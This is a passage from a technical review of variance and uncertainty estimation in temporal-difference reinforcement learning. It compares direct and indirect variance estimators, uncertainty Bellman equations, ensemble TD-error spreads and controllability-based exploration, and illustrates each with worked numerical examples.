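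Perfect values can make an estimator noisier, as a small change to state B shows. If B's reward is 110 or 90 instead of 10 or −10, its value becomes 100 and its return variance remains 100. The mean squared return is 10,100, and each squared reward is 2,000 above or below that. Suppose all the estimates are exact and ᾱ = 0.1.

| After one visit to B | B pays 110 | B pays 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 | 100 |
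| Indirect, V also learning with step size 0.1 | 99 | 99 |
| Indirect, V fixed at 100 | 300 | −100 |

A payment of 110 raises M by 200. If V learns at the same rate, it rises to 101 and V² rises by 201, so the two changes almost cancel. If V does not change, that one payment triples the variance estimate. The indirect method therefore depends on matching errors in M and V occurring together. The direct method subtracts V from the reward before squaring, so it avoids these large numbers.

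In a further test with all estimates starting at their true values, Sherstan and colleagues varied the ratio between the step sizes over 30 runs of 2,000 episodes. The direct method was largely insensitive to the ratio. VTD had a larger mean squared error except when the step sizes were equal or the second step size was very small. The step sizes cannot always be kept equal, because some methods set them automatically from each learner's own errors. With one such method, ADADELTA, the step sizes became unequal and VTD was again noisier.

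The same reasoning suggests that the gap grows with the size of the returns. Sherstan and colleagues mention a helicopter-hovering task in which the penalty for a crash is a million points. The square of that is a trillion, and they doubt that anyone could estimate the second moment well from a reasonable amount of data, though they did not test this. The direct method would also have trouble there, since a crash that the values do not predict gives a TD error of about a million. The direct method's advantage is largest when the returns are large and fairly predictable.

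Their second test problem had five states with random transitions and a different discount and λ in each. The methods gave similar results both with on-policy data and when estimating the variance of a target policy's return from off-policy data. For the reweighted return, VTD was noisier, most clearly in one of the five states. It was also slightly noisier when only the value learner used traces. Unequal step sizes caused much larger differences than these.

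### When the values are wrong and stay wrong

The recursion behind the direct method assumes exact values, so one would expect the method to do worst when the values are inexact. The running example shows what each method converges to when a single value is off by 1. The true variance at A is 43.74.

| Error in the values | Direct estimate at A | Indirect estimate at A |
|---|---|---|
| V(A) too high by 1 | 44.74 | 39.14 |
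| V(A) too low by 1 | 44.74 | 46.34 |
| V(B) too high by 1 | 42.93 | 43.74 |
| V(B) too low by 1 | 46.17 | 43.74 |
| Average | 44.65 | 43.24 |

On average, the indirect estimates are closer to the true variance (0.5 too low) than the direct estimates (0.9 too high), but their mean squared error is larger (6.98 against 2.14). The larger error comes from errors in V(A), which the indirect method squares and subtracts. An error in V(B) doesn't affect the indirect estimate at A, but only because the reward from A is zero. With a nonzero reward, V(B) would enter through the term 2γRV(S′).

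Sherstan and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested fixed random errors in the values on the five-state random process. They drew the errors uniformly from a range whose width was a fraction of the largest true value (about 1.55). For each error size, they did 120 runs of 80,000 steps and analyzed only the last 10,000 steps of each, after the variance estimates had settled. They used the best of nine step sizes for each method and error size.

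The direct method's estimates were too high on average, while VTD's average was closer to the true variance, either unchanged or slightly too low. But VTD's estimates were much more scattered, and the direct method appeared less affected by wrong values when the experimenters summed the mean squared errors over all the states.

The direct method is the better choice for an agent that has only one set of values, as is normal, because it cannot average away the variation between runs. Someone who trains many agents and averages their variance estimates might prefer the indirect method. An estimate that tends to be too high makes an agent overcautious, while one that tends to be too low leads it to underestimate risk.

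### Large problems: linear approximation

Most of the convergence theory concerns linear function approximation, the simplest form. The learner describes each state by a list of numbers, called features, computes an estimate as a weighted sum of them, and adjusts the weights.

Tamar and colleagues worked with episodes that are certain to end, a fixed policy, and separate sets of features for V and M. In general, no choice of weights satisfies both Bellman equations exactly, so they look for weights that satisfy them after a projection. The projection replaces the right-hand side of each equation with the closest function the features can express, counting frequently visited states more heavily. They prove that, in a suitably weighted measure of distance, applying the equations and then projecting multiplies the distance between any two candidate solutions by at most some factor β < 1. There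 is therefore exactly one solution. Its distance from the true V and M is at most 1/(1 − β) times that of the closest approximation the features allow, which is a weak guarantee when β is near 1.

They give several ways to find the solution. A version of TD(0) makes small corrections to the weights at the end of each episode, and it converges with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Both sets of weights can use the same step sizes, because the updates to V don't depend on M, and M converges once V has converged. A least-squares version, LSTD, averages the relevant quantities over all the episodes and solves two sets of linear equations. It also converges with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows.

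None of this prevents the estimated variance from being negative. In an undiscounted random walk over 30 states, they fitted V with a straight line and M with a parabola, and the estimated variance was negative in the last two states. Setting negative estimates to zero is easy but discards any information they contain. They prefer to require M ≥ V² in a chosen set of states. Since V does not depend on M, the agent can learn V first, which makes the requirement a linear constraint on the weights of M. They prove that this version also converges when the discount is below 1. In the random walk, it made the variance positive everywhere with little effect on the error, although they note that such constraints can increase the error in other cases.

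They also propose a simpler remedy, using the same features for V and M and including a constant among them. They state that this guarantees a non-negative variance for a direct least-squares fit, and leave open whether the guarantee also holds for TD solutions. The guarantee needs an extra condition. For example, suppose three equally common states give rewards of exactly 0, 1 and 2, after which the episode ends, and the features are a constant and the reward. The values fit perfectly. The squared returns are 0, 1 and 4, and the best straight line through them is −1/3 at the first state, so the variance estimate there is also −1/3. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which requires the fit at each state to be an average of the true figures with no negative weights. Non-overlapping tiles, which group neighbouring states together, meet that condition, but a sloping line doesn't. The direct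 estimator gives 0 in all three states in this example, since every TD error is 0.

### The option-pricing test

Tamar and colleagues tested whether their method was useful in practice by applying it to an American put option, a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price at any time up to a deadline. The state is the current price and the time. The price goes up or down by a fixed factor at each of 20 steps, and the policy is to sell as soon as the price falls below a threshold that depends on the time. They simulated 10,000 episodes from each of 323 states to get nearly exact figures for comparison.

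LSTD estimated the standard deviation much more accurately than Monte Carlo did from the same data when there were a few thousand episodes or fewer. Monte Carlo could not estimate it with 323 episodes or fewer, because a single return from each state has no sample variance. With more data the gap closed, since the features limited how accurate LSTD could become.

The map of standard deviations also had sharp ridges at prices within a move or two of the selling threshold. States on either side of a ridge had about the same value but very different variances. LSTD reproduced these ridges from 2,000 episodes, though it smoothed them somewhat. The test shows that TD methods can estimate a useful variance from modest amounts of data, but not that the indirect method is the best of them, because the only other methods tested were Monte Carlo and a regression on complete returns.

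### The direct method with linear features

The theory is harder for the direct estimator because the second learner's reward, δ², contains squares of the value weights. Bennett proved in 2021 that the estimator converges with probability 1 to a single solution under linear approximation, but with several restrictions. Neither learner uses traces. Each transition is drawn independently, whereas a real agent's transitions follow one another. Rewards and features are bounded, and a projection step keeps the weights within a fixed region. The proof also treats the second learner as the faster of the two, so the values hardly change while it learns and its task is an ordinary TD problem. In Bennett's experiments the method was stable without the projection and with constant step sizes, which the theorem does not cover.

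Even a unique solution can be poor. Suppose the features in the running example cannot distinguish B from C, so the two share one value and one variance. The shared value is 2, the average of 0 and 4, and the TD errors at A are always 0. The squared errors average 104 at B and 4 at C, so the shared variance is 54. The estimate at A is 0.81 × 54 = 43.74, which is correct. But an agent choosing between B and C would see a variance of 54 for both B, a gamble of ±10, and C, a certain reward of 4. The indirect method has the same solution here, so the problem comes from the features.

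In other problems the choice of method matters a lot. Sherstan and colleagues compared the direct method with VTD on a version of the 30-state random walk, in which the agent moves towards the end with probability 0.7, back with probability 0.3, and loses 1 point per step. The value learner used a constant and the position as features, and the second learner also used the position squared. Both methods used the step size that worked best for VTD. Over 100 runs, the direct method's estimates were far more accurate.

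The walk is a hard case for the indirect method. Starting from the far end, it takes about 75 steps on average, with a variance a little under 400, so the mean squared return is about 6,000. A 1% error in the mean squared return therefore causes an error of about 15% in the variance estimate. The features also suit the variance better than the mean squared return, because only the variance grows almost linearly with distance from the end.

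Bennett studied a shorter walk of 11 states and calculated the solutions of both methods for 441 combinations of trace settings. The direct method's worst solution was more accurate than VTD's best. With a table instead of features, and without traces, the two methods barely differed over 12 runs of 125,000 steps. In both, the variance estimates improved little until the values were fairly accurate, then improved quickly. The variance estimates available to an agent early in training are therefore poor.

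Bennett also tested C51, a 2017 algorithm by Bellemare, Dabney and Munos that learns a probability for each of 51 possible returns. The variance can be calculated from these probabilities. C51 was very steady even with large step sizes, but it learned more slowly than the direct method, and its final variance estimates were less accurate than those of either TD method. However, C51 has the larger task of learning the whole distribution of returns, and Bennett warns that the ranking may not hold in other problems.

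### How much experience it takes

The convergence theorems describe what happens with unlimited data. Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, gives a bound for a finite amount. It covers the indirect estimator with a table, learning V and M online from a single unbroken run of experience, which may come from a different policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, every value and every variance is within ε of the truth, for ε up to 1, after a number of steps of order

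ϱH⁵ / (με²) + h

The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it describes how the requirement grows and not how many steps a particular problem needs.

- H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.
- μ is the share of time the agent spends in its least-visited state.
- ϱ is the largest importance ratio, or 1 for on-policy data.
- h is the longest average time between any two states when the process runs backwards.

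The corresponding bound for values alone has H³ in place of H⁵, so doubling the horizon multiplies the first term by 32 for the variance and by 8 for the values. Part of that difference comes from the units, since a return can be as large as H and its variance as large as H²/4. Estimating a variance to within 1 therefore requires much greater relative accuracy than estimating a value to within 1.

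The proof is harder because the term 2γRV(S′) is wrong for as long as V is wrong. Peng compares the learner with an imaginary one that knows the true values, and shows that over the second half of the run the difference between them depends on the largest remaining value error. The algorithm also limits variance estimates to between 0 and H²/4, which would have raised the −3.24 in the worked update from A to C to 0.

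The factor μ matters most for risk. If the agent spends one step in a thousand in some dangerous state, the first term is at least a thousand times H⁵/ε². Some dependence on how rarely a state is visited is unavoidable. Peng gives a two-state example in which the reward in a rare state could be either 0 or 1. Until the agent reaches that state, its data are the same in both cases, so no estimation method can distinguish them. The argument is about values, but it also applies to variance, because the agent can't tell whether the reward in an unvisited state is fixed or random.

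The H³ bound for values is close to the best possible, as Peng shows with a matching lower bound for certain classes of problem. The paper has no such lower bound for variances, so H⁵ may be more than necessary. The step sizes for the variance also depend on μ, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to guess. The bound doesn't cover the direct estimator, which did better in most of the experiments.

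### Neural networks

None of these theorems covers neural networks. Peng's result assumes a tabular representation, and the results of Tamar and colleagues and of Bennett assume features that stay fixed while the weights change. A neural network in effect learns its own features, so the functions it can express no longer form the linear subspace onto which the linear proofs project. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that the estimates converge or that the solution is unique, and they give no bound on the error.

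With the direct method, the second network's rewards also depend on the value network. Whenever the value network changes, δ² changes in many states, including states the agent has not visited for a long time. If the value network cannot fit some region well, the second network will learn a high variance there even if the returns are deterministic. Designers can easily restrict the second network to nonnegative outputs, which rules out estimates like −3.24, but its positive estimates can be just as inaccurate.

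## Chance outcomes and the learner's own ignorance

When an agent estimates a high variance for the temporal-difference error at a state, outcomes there may depend on chance, or the agent's value estimates may still be wrong. Variation that comes from chance is called aleatoric uncertainty, and the learner's ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty. They call for different responses because further visits to the state reduce only the learner's ignorance.

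*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty in TD learning to random rewards, random transitions and the policy's random choices. More data does not remove this randomness. What counts as chance also depends on what the agent observes. The can-collecting robot could learn to predict some of its battery failures if it had a thermometer.

### Three variances at state B

The return variance at B, the gamble of ±10, is 100 however well the agent knows the state.

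The posterior variance measures how uncertain the agent should be about v(B), given its data. Suppose the agent knows that B gives a reward of either +10 or −10, but at first considers every probability of +10 equally likely. The value could then be anything from −10 to 10, with a variance of 33.3. After n visits, half of which gave +10, the variance by Bayes' rule is 100/(n + 3). After 400 visits it is about 0.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

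The run-to-run variance is the variance of the estimate V(B) across agents, each trained on its own experience. If V(B) is the plain average of 400 rewards, this variance is 100/400 = 0.25, so the standard error is 0.5, which matches the posterior.

TD(0) with a constant step size α doesn't take a plain average. Each visit replaces V with (1 − α)V + αR, where R is the new reward. The new reward is independent of the old estimate, so in the long run the variance W of the estimate must satisfy

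W = (1 − α)²W + 100α²

which gives W = 100α/(2 − α). With α = 0.1 that is 5.26, a standard deviation of 2.3. The estimate is as noisy as an average of only 19 rewards, because the update keeps discounting older ones. Four million visits would leave it just as noisy as 400.

| State B | Return variance | Posterior variance | Run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 visits, plain average | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
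| 400 visits, step size 0.1 | 100 | 0.25 | 5.26 |
| No visits, estimate starts at 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 0 |

In the last row every agent has the same estimate because none of them has learned anything. Agreement between training runs therefore doesn't show that the value is well known.

A constant step size does make sense if the world changes. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses a standard rule for tracking an average that drifts over time:

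P′ = (P + d)N / (P + d + N)

Here P is the posterior variance before an observation, P′ is the variance after it, N is the noise variance of one observation, and d is the variance of the drift between observations. With N = 100 and no drift, P falls towards zero and is roughly 100/n after n observations. With N = 100 and d = 1, P settles at about 9.5, and the best weight for each new reward settles at 0.095, close to a step size of 0.1. With N = 1 and the same drift, P settles at about 0.6. Chance and ignorance are different quantities, but noisier observations leave the learner more ignorant after the same number of observations.

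### Noise in the estimates themselves

The formula for W works at B because the episode ends there. At A, the target contains V(B) or V(C), and V(B) is noisy. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, study this in a simplified setting. In each phase, the learner draws n short trajectories from every state and then replaces all its values at once with the average targets. This behaves much like TD learning with a fixed step size, so the learner's values keep fluctuating around the true values even if they start there.

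Pan and Schölkopf prove that the variance of the TD estimates is, in the long run, no larger than that of Monte Carlo estimates with the same n. In the running example, TD has the lower variance at A because it uses more of B's rewards. With n = 8, Monte Carlo averages eight returns from A, which gives a variance of 43.74/8 = 5.47. Only about four of those episodes pass through B, so the estimate at A depends on about four of B's rewards. The TD learner estimates V(B) from eight separate visits to B, and its variance at A is 3.25. If A always led to B, both methods would use eight of B's rewards, and both variances would be 10.1.

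Their experiments used a loop of eight states with a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 runs for each setting. When the agent always moved on to the next state, TD ended with the same error as Monte Carlo. When the agent had a one-in-four chance of staying in place at each step, TD's error fell. The return variance was the same in both cases, since the rewards were the same in every state. The extra randomness helped because trajectories that started in the same state ended in different states, whose estimates had partly independent errors.

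Pan and Schölkopf also tested a learner that estimates how much each action contributes to the return and subtracts that estimate. When the agent's own random actions caused all the variation, this removed almost all of the noise from the updates. The run-to-run variance therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the environment. Their proofs assume the phased setting or independently drawn transitions, and Pan and Schölkopf leave open how far the results extend to an agent that learns from consecutive transitions.

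### From large errors to an uncertain value

It is tempting to conclude that a state with a high TD-error variance has an uncertain value. The argument needs four premises.

1. The TD errors in state s vary a lot.
2. Their variance measures the noise in the data from which the agent learns v(s).
3. For a given number of visits, noisier data give a less precise estimate.
4. The agent has visited s about as often as the states it is comparing with s.

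Together they imply that the agent knows less about v(s) than about the values of the other states.

Premise 3 is true for a plain average, whose standard error is the noise's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of visits. After ten visits to each state, the standard error is 3.2 at B and 0 at C. The conclusion is therefore right for these two states when they have been visited equally often.

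Premise 4 is often false. Suppose a state E pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its one-step variance is 1. Four visits to E give a value estimate with a standard error of 0.5, the same as 400 visits to B. After 40,000 visits to B, the standard error there is 0.05. The agent's estimate of B's value is then ten times as precise as its estimate of E's, although the TD errors at B still have 100 times the variance of those at E.

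A state the agent has never visited causes the opposite mistake. It has produced no TD errors, so premise 1 does not apply. In a table, its variance estimate stays at its starting value, usually 0, so an agent that took low variance as a sign of knowledge would be most confident where it had no data. With function approximation, the estimate changes, but only because the agent has learned about other states with similar features.

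Premise 2 can fail because the agent's own estimates are part of the target. Suppose A always leads to B. Once V(A) equals 0.9V(B), every TD error at A is zero. But V(A) is then only as reliable as V(B), which the agent may have estimated from a single visit.

Early in training, large errors are better evidence of ignorance, because many of them come from wrong values. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), which uses uncertainty to choose which past experience to learn from again, defines total uncertainty as the expected squared difference between the target and the estimate. The aleatoric part is what would remain with the best possible estimate, and the epistemic part is the rest. These are, respectively, the one-step variance and the squared Bellman error from the earlier split of the squared TD error. The false variance that an untrained agent finds at C is therefore all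 epistemic.

The definition is useful because an agent can often estimate the total and the aleatoric part more easily than the epistemic part, which it can then find by subtraction. However, the definition measures how wrong an estimate is, not how unsure the agent should be. An untrained agent with V(B) = 0 has no epistemic uncertainty at B by this definition, because its first guess happens to be right.

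### A Bellman equation for ignorance

To measure ignorance over many steps, an agent needs a local quantity that shrinks as data accumulate. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) provides one. It starts with a Bayesian agent that has a probability distribution over mean rewards and transition probabilities. Each possible set of these implies a value for every state. The posterior variance is the spread of those values, given the data so far.

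Written for state values with a discount, their equation is

u(s) = ν(s) + γ²E[u(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

where the expectation uses the agent's average beliefs about the transition probabilities. It has the same form as the recursion for the return variance, including the squared discount, but the local term ν(s) replaces the squared TD error:

ν(s) = Var(mean reward) + Q² × Σ Var(p(s′)) / E[p(s′)]

The variances and the expectation here describe the agent's beliefs. The sum is over possible next states, p(s′) is the probability of moving to s′, and Q bounds the size of any value. Under common assumptions about the agent's initial beliefs, ν(s) is at most a constant divided by the number of visits. As the number of visits grows, u(B) shrinks towards zero, but the return variance at B stays at 100.

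O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is never smaller than the posterior variance. They assume that the agent can't return to a state within an episode, that the mean rewards lie in a known range, and that the policy is fixed. They added the discount later for their practical algorithm.

Adding variances over time works much better than adding standard deviations, which many earlier exploration methods in effect did. Suppose one action gives a single reward with variance σ², and another leads through a chain of H states, each giving an independent reward with variance σ²/H. After n tries of each action, the uncertainty equation correctly gives a variance of σ²/n for the agent's estimate of either action's value, which is a standard deviation of σ/√n. Adding the standard deviations along the chain instead gives σ√(H/n), which is too large by a factor of √H. In a test with H = 10, where the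 single reward was the better choice, an agent using the uncertainty equation learned this much sooner than one using the summed standard deviations.

They also tested a neural-network version on 57 Atari games. It estimated ν from how much the network's features for a state differed from those it had already seen, as a substitute for counting visits. The network learned u alongside its values and used it to randomise its choice of actions. They ran each method three times, over 200 million frames per game. A version that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time scored highest in 32 games, the one-step version in 14, and DQN, the standard value-learning network they started from, in one. The median score rose from 79% of a human expert's with DQN to 126% with the 150-step version, but the mean fell from 689% to 440%, which they attribute to one game with extreme scores.

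The theory doesn't explain these results, because in Atari the agent can return to earlier states, its policy keeps changing, and the network solves the equation only approximately. O'Donoghue and colleagues call the method a heuristic for this reason. Markou and Rasmussen later found, in small problems with a table of values, that the bound was loose enough to make exploration less efficient.

### The exact equation

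The bound is loose because the equation averages variances over next states. The return variance at A includes half of B's variance because half of all episodes go through B. The value of A is an average in which v(B) has weight one half, so ignorance about v(B) contributes only a quarter of its variance, but O'Donoghue and colleagues' equation includes half of it. The same difference between the variance of an average and the average of the variances explains why TD was less noisy than Monte Carlo at A.

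Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, correct for this. They assume that no state repeats within an episode and that what the agent learns about transitions from one state tells it nothing about transitions from another. The posterior variance U then satisfies an equation with no inequality in it:

U(s) = γ²d(s) + γ²E[U(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

The local term d(s) is the difference between two variances. The first is the variance of the next state's value under the agent's average beliefs about values and transitions. The second is the same variance calculated within each model the agent considers possible, then averaged over those models. Subtracting the second from the first removes the chance variation that would remain even if the agent knew the true model. The main theorem assumes the rewards are known. If they aren't, the right-hand side also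 includes the posterior variance of the mean reward.

Suppose the agent has visited A 800 times and gone to B and C 400 times each. It knows that C pays 4, but it has had to learn B's average reward and the probability of reaching B, starting from the belief that every probability was equally likely. The posterior variance at B is 0.248. Under the average beliefs the next value is 0 or 4 with equal chance, which is a variance of 4. In most of the possible models v(B) isn't exactly 0, and the average variance is slightly higher, about 4.057. So the local term is negative:

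d(A) = 4 − 4.057 = −0.057

U(A) = 0.81 × (−0.057 + ½ × 0.248) = 0.054

Several other figures describe the same state. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues proposed a tighter bound, which Luis and colleagues used as their main comparison.

| Quantity at A | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 43.74 | 6.6 |
| Bound of O'Donoghue and colleagues, with Q = 20 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Bound of Zhou and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.32 |
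| Exact posterior variance | 0.054 | 0.23 |

Even the loosest bound is about 1/70 of the return variance. An agent that used the return variance to measure its ignorance would make a far larger error than one that used any of these equations.

The correction disappears when the agent knows the values of the next states, or when neither the environment nor the policy involves chance. In a small example from Luis and colleagues, the 2020 bound is 21.3, while the true posterior variance is 15.7.

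Luis and colleagues tested the equation in several exploration problems. In DeepSea, where only one long sequence of moves leads to the reward, their agent learned fastest and wasted the fewest episodes. It also did best in a maze of seven rooms, although an agent can revisit states there, which the theory excludes. On a pendulum with random noise added to its angle, it outperformed an agent using the 2020 bound at all three noise levels. But an agent that averaged its networks' value estimates and ignored their disagreement also did well on the pendulum and on three simulated walking tasks. They therefore draw no broad conclusions from these results.

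With neural networks the assumptions fail, and the negative local terms could produce a negative variance. The researchers usually set those terms to zero, which turns the exact answer back into an upper bound, though a tighter one than before. A longer follow-up, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), replaces this with an approximation better suited to networks. One setting determines whether the agent seeks out uncertain values, which helps it explore, or avoids them, which helps when it must learn from a fixed dataset. Luis and colleagues report better results than other uncertainty estimates in both uses.

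### Holding the transition fixed

These equations need a model of the environment or something like a visit count. Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, return to TD errors but measure a different spread. They calculate the TD error of one recorded transition under many possible settings of the value network's parameters. The reward and next state stay the same, so any difference between the errors comes from the parameters.

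In practice, researchers train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from partly different data. Suppose three members estimate V(B) as 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1.

| Outcome at B | Error with V(B) = 0.4 | Error with V(B) = −0.5 | Error with V(B) = 0.1 | Standard deviation across members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 0.46 |
| −10 | −10.4 | −9.5 | −10.1 | 0.46 |

Each column shows how one member's error varies with chance, and every column has a variance of 100. Each row shows how much the members disagree about a single outcome. All six errors are about 10 in size, but the spread within a row is only 0.46. If the members agreed completely, that spread would be zero, but each column would still have a variance of 100.

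The method measures only part of the agent's ignorance. If A always leads to B and every member has learned V(A) = 0.9V(B), the errors at A are zero in every member, even if the members disagree about V(B). The disagreement appears only on transitions out of B. Flennerhag and colleagues therefore add the standard deviation to the reward of a separate exploration policy, which can then learn that A leads to something uncertain.

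The cancellation also reduces errors that successive states share. Suppose the ensemble's average overestimates every value by the same amount b. In a TD error, most of this cancels and leaves (γ − 1)b, which is 1% of b in size when γ = 0.99. Errors in the estimated variance shrink in a similar way if they are alike in successive states, but the method gains little if they change sharply from one state to the next.

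Its accuracy also depends on how the ensemble's members are trained. If they all store their values in a table and learn from the same transitions in the same order, with a step size of 0.1, each visit to B reduces their differences by 10%. After 44 visits, less than 1% of their initial disagreement remains, even though the mean of 44 rewards still has a standard error of about 1.5. If each member learns from independent experience, the standard deviation across members never falls below about 2.3, the run-to-run standard deviation found earlier. The ensemble of Flennerhag and colleagues lies between these extremes, because each member learns from a random part of a shared memory.

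They tested it on DeepSea in many sizes, with and without random bad moves. Of the seven methods compared, only theirs was close to optimal in both versions. Methods that sampled from an estimated distribution over values did well without the random moves but much worse with them. The most direct evidence for their method is that performance dropped when they replaced the spread of the TD errors with the spread of the values and changed nothing else. On seven Atari games known to be hard to explore, they ran each agent eight times for 20 billion steps, and their agent's average score relative to humans was 30% higher than the baselines'. But in one of those games, Montezuma's Revenge, their agent scored about 5,200, while the reported scores of two methods that reward novelty were about 10,000, although under different training conditions.

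Ensemble members also need to disagree where there are no data. A common way to ensure this is to add a fixed random function, called a prior, to each network, so that learning overrides it only where the agent has experience. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that ordinary TD learning can stop this from working, because the trainable part of the network has to compensate for the prior in both the present state's estimate and the target. In a cart-and-pole task, the resulting uncertainty was fairly uniform across familiar and unfamiliar states. Learning the rewards separately from the bootstrapped part helped, but not for every choice of prior, and the values remained poor in some rarely visited regions.

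Another approach keeps track of how the errors in different values are related. The spread of the TD error on a move from A to B across plausible values is

Var(δ) = γ²Var(V(B)) + Var(V(A)) − 2γCov(V(A), V(B))

The last term, the covariance, makes the spread vanish when A always leads to B. *Generalized Kalman filter based temporal difference reinforcement learning* (2026) updates a posterior mean and covariance for the value function directly from the Bellman equation. A full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of values, so it becomes too large to store when there are many states.

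### Estimating noise and disagreement together

An agent can also estimate both kinds of uncertainty and use each to decide how much to learn from an error. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this with an ensemble of five critics. Each critic has an extra output that describes the noise in its TD errors. The agent also compares the five critics' errors on the same transition.

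For the noise, they replace the usual bell curve with a family of distributions whose density is proportional to

exp(−(|δ|/a)^β)

The scale a sets the width of the error distribution, and the shape β sets how common extreme errors are. The distribution is Gaussian when β = 2, and smaller values make extreme errors more common. The method fixes a at 1, and the network learns only β. The variance is then 0.5 for β = 2 and 2 for β = 1. Critics with a larger β, and so a smaller estimated noise variance, receive more weight. To measure disagreement among the critics, the method takes the variance of the five errors and adjusts it for how heavy their tails are. It then gives less weight to transitions on which the critics disagree.

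With its scale fixed, the model can't represent errors that are large but never extreme. At B the errors are always ±10, with a variance of 100. The model can reach that variance only with β near 0.5, which implies very heavy tails, even though no actual error is larger than 10. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their choice mixes scale with shape, but found that learning both parameters made training less efficient.

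The evidence for heavy tails also needs care because the plots pool TD errors from many states, as the paper that presents them notes. The pooled errors include more extreme values than a bell curve would, but pooling can produce heavy tails even when no individual state has them. If an agent spends one step in ten at B, where its errors are ±10, and the rest at C, where they are 0, the combined errors have much heavier tails than a bell curve, although the errors at each state do not.

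The shape output improved several learning curves on simulated robots, including those for HalfCheetah and Hopper, but other results were mixed. The tail-adjusted disagreement measure often performed about the same as an earlier measure that used only the variance of the critics' values. These comparisons are hard to weigh because Kim and colleagues don't report how many runs they made. In their July 2026 revision, they describe both parts as heuristics, not calibrated measures of uncertainty. Five errors are too few to estimate the heaviness of a tail reliably. Kim and colleagues also say that their simulations don't establish safety or reliability in real systems.

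## Controllability, or preferring actions with small temporal-difference errors

A large TD error can come from chance or from a poor value estimate, and a cautious agent may want to avoid both. In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, Gehring and Precup (2013) use this idea in an exploration method that gives the agent a bonus for actions whose effects it can predict. They call these actions controllable. Many other exploration methods give a bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes, which Gehring and Precup argue is risky where mistakes have serious consequences. Such a bonus also wastes visits where the uncertainty comes from chance, because further visits don't reduce it.

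### Learning and using controllability

The method uses action values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Controllability is minus the expected size of the TD error:

κ(s, a) = −E[|δₜ| | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Gehring and Precup write C for controllability, but C already names a state in the running example. Controllability is at most 0, and higher is better. With exact values, it is −1.8 at A, −10 at B and 0 at C.

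The agent learns κ from the TD errors that it already calculates for Q:

κ(s, a) ← κ(s, a) − α′(|δ| + κ(s, a))

The step size α′ is smaller than the value learner's α, so that the values settle first. If α′ is 0.01 and κ starts at 0, the first visit to B gives an error of size 10 and moves κ(B) to −0.1. It takes 69 visits to get halfway to −10. An action that the agent has never tried keeps its starting score. If that score is 0, the action looks perfectly controllable, so the method can discourage visits to a dangerous state only after the first one.

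The agent then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ωκ(s, a), where the weight ω sets how cautious it is. Suppose it can choose between the gamble at B and a certain loss of 1. The gamble scores 0 − 10ω and the certain loss scores −1, so the agent chooses the certain loss when ω is above 0.1.

The method adds little computation, and with linear function approximation the computation grows linearly with the number of features. Gehring and Precup state, without giving the proof, that Q and κ both converge for a fixed policy. If the policy changes during learning, guaranteeing convergence would require it to change slowly and smoothly. For the agent to end up with the highest-value policy, the influence of κ would also have to fade over time. Gehring and Precup consider this impractical and don't pursue it.

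### Absolute or squared errors

Gehring and Precup use absolute errors because a few outliers can dominate an average of squares. If 99 errors have size 1 and one has size 100, the mean absolute error is about 2, while the root mean square is about 10. TD errors are especially noisy because the values and the policy keep changing while the agent learns.

This robustness has a drawback for a safety method, because the rare large error may be the one that matters. Suppose one action wins or loses 2 with equal probability, and another wins 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 99 with probability 0.01. Both have value 0. Their variances are 4 and 99, but their mean absolute errors are 2 and 1.98, so the method ranks the second action slightly higher.

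### Looking ahead

Controllability in its basic form covers a single step, so it misses the gamble behind the quiet version of A, where C pays 0 and the TD errors at A are always 0. Gehring and Precup also give a version that looks further ahead:

κ(s, a) ← κ(s, a) − α′(κ(s, a) + |δ| − γ₂κ(s′, a′))

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ₂ is a separate discount for controllability. With γ₂ = 0.9, the score at the quiet version of A becomes 0.9 × ½ × (−10) = −4.5, so the score now reflects the gamble at B one step earlier.

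This version adds up the sizes of the errors, which does not measure the spread of the return. Without discounting, a path with 100 independent errors of ±1 has a look-ahead score of −100, but its return has a standard deviation of 10 because gains and losses partly cancel. A single gamble of ±50 scores −50, so the agent would prefer it even though its standard deviation is five times as large.

### A grid, two paths and a helicopter

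The first of their three tests was an 18 × 18 grid with a fixed goal and several "slippery" patches. A move normally gave a reward of −1. A move out of a slippery square gave a random reward between −12 and 10, which also averages −1, and running into the edge gave −10. The agent started each episode on a random square and had 150 steps to reach the goal. The baseline was Sarsa, a standard method that updates Q using the action the agent actually takes next. Over 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each, adding controllability made learning faster and the returns less variable. Intermediate values of ω gave the most consistent final value estimates at every step size they tried.

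It is not obvious why the agent avoided the patches, because only the move *out* of a slippery square is noisy. The agent loses the usual 1 point when it steps onto a patch, so with exact values that step has a TD error close to zero. Once the agent is on the patch, all four moves are about equally noisy, with a mean absolute TD error of about 5.5. One-step controllability would therefore give the agent almost no reason to go around the patches.

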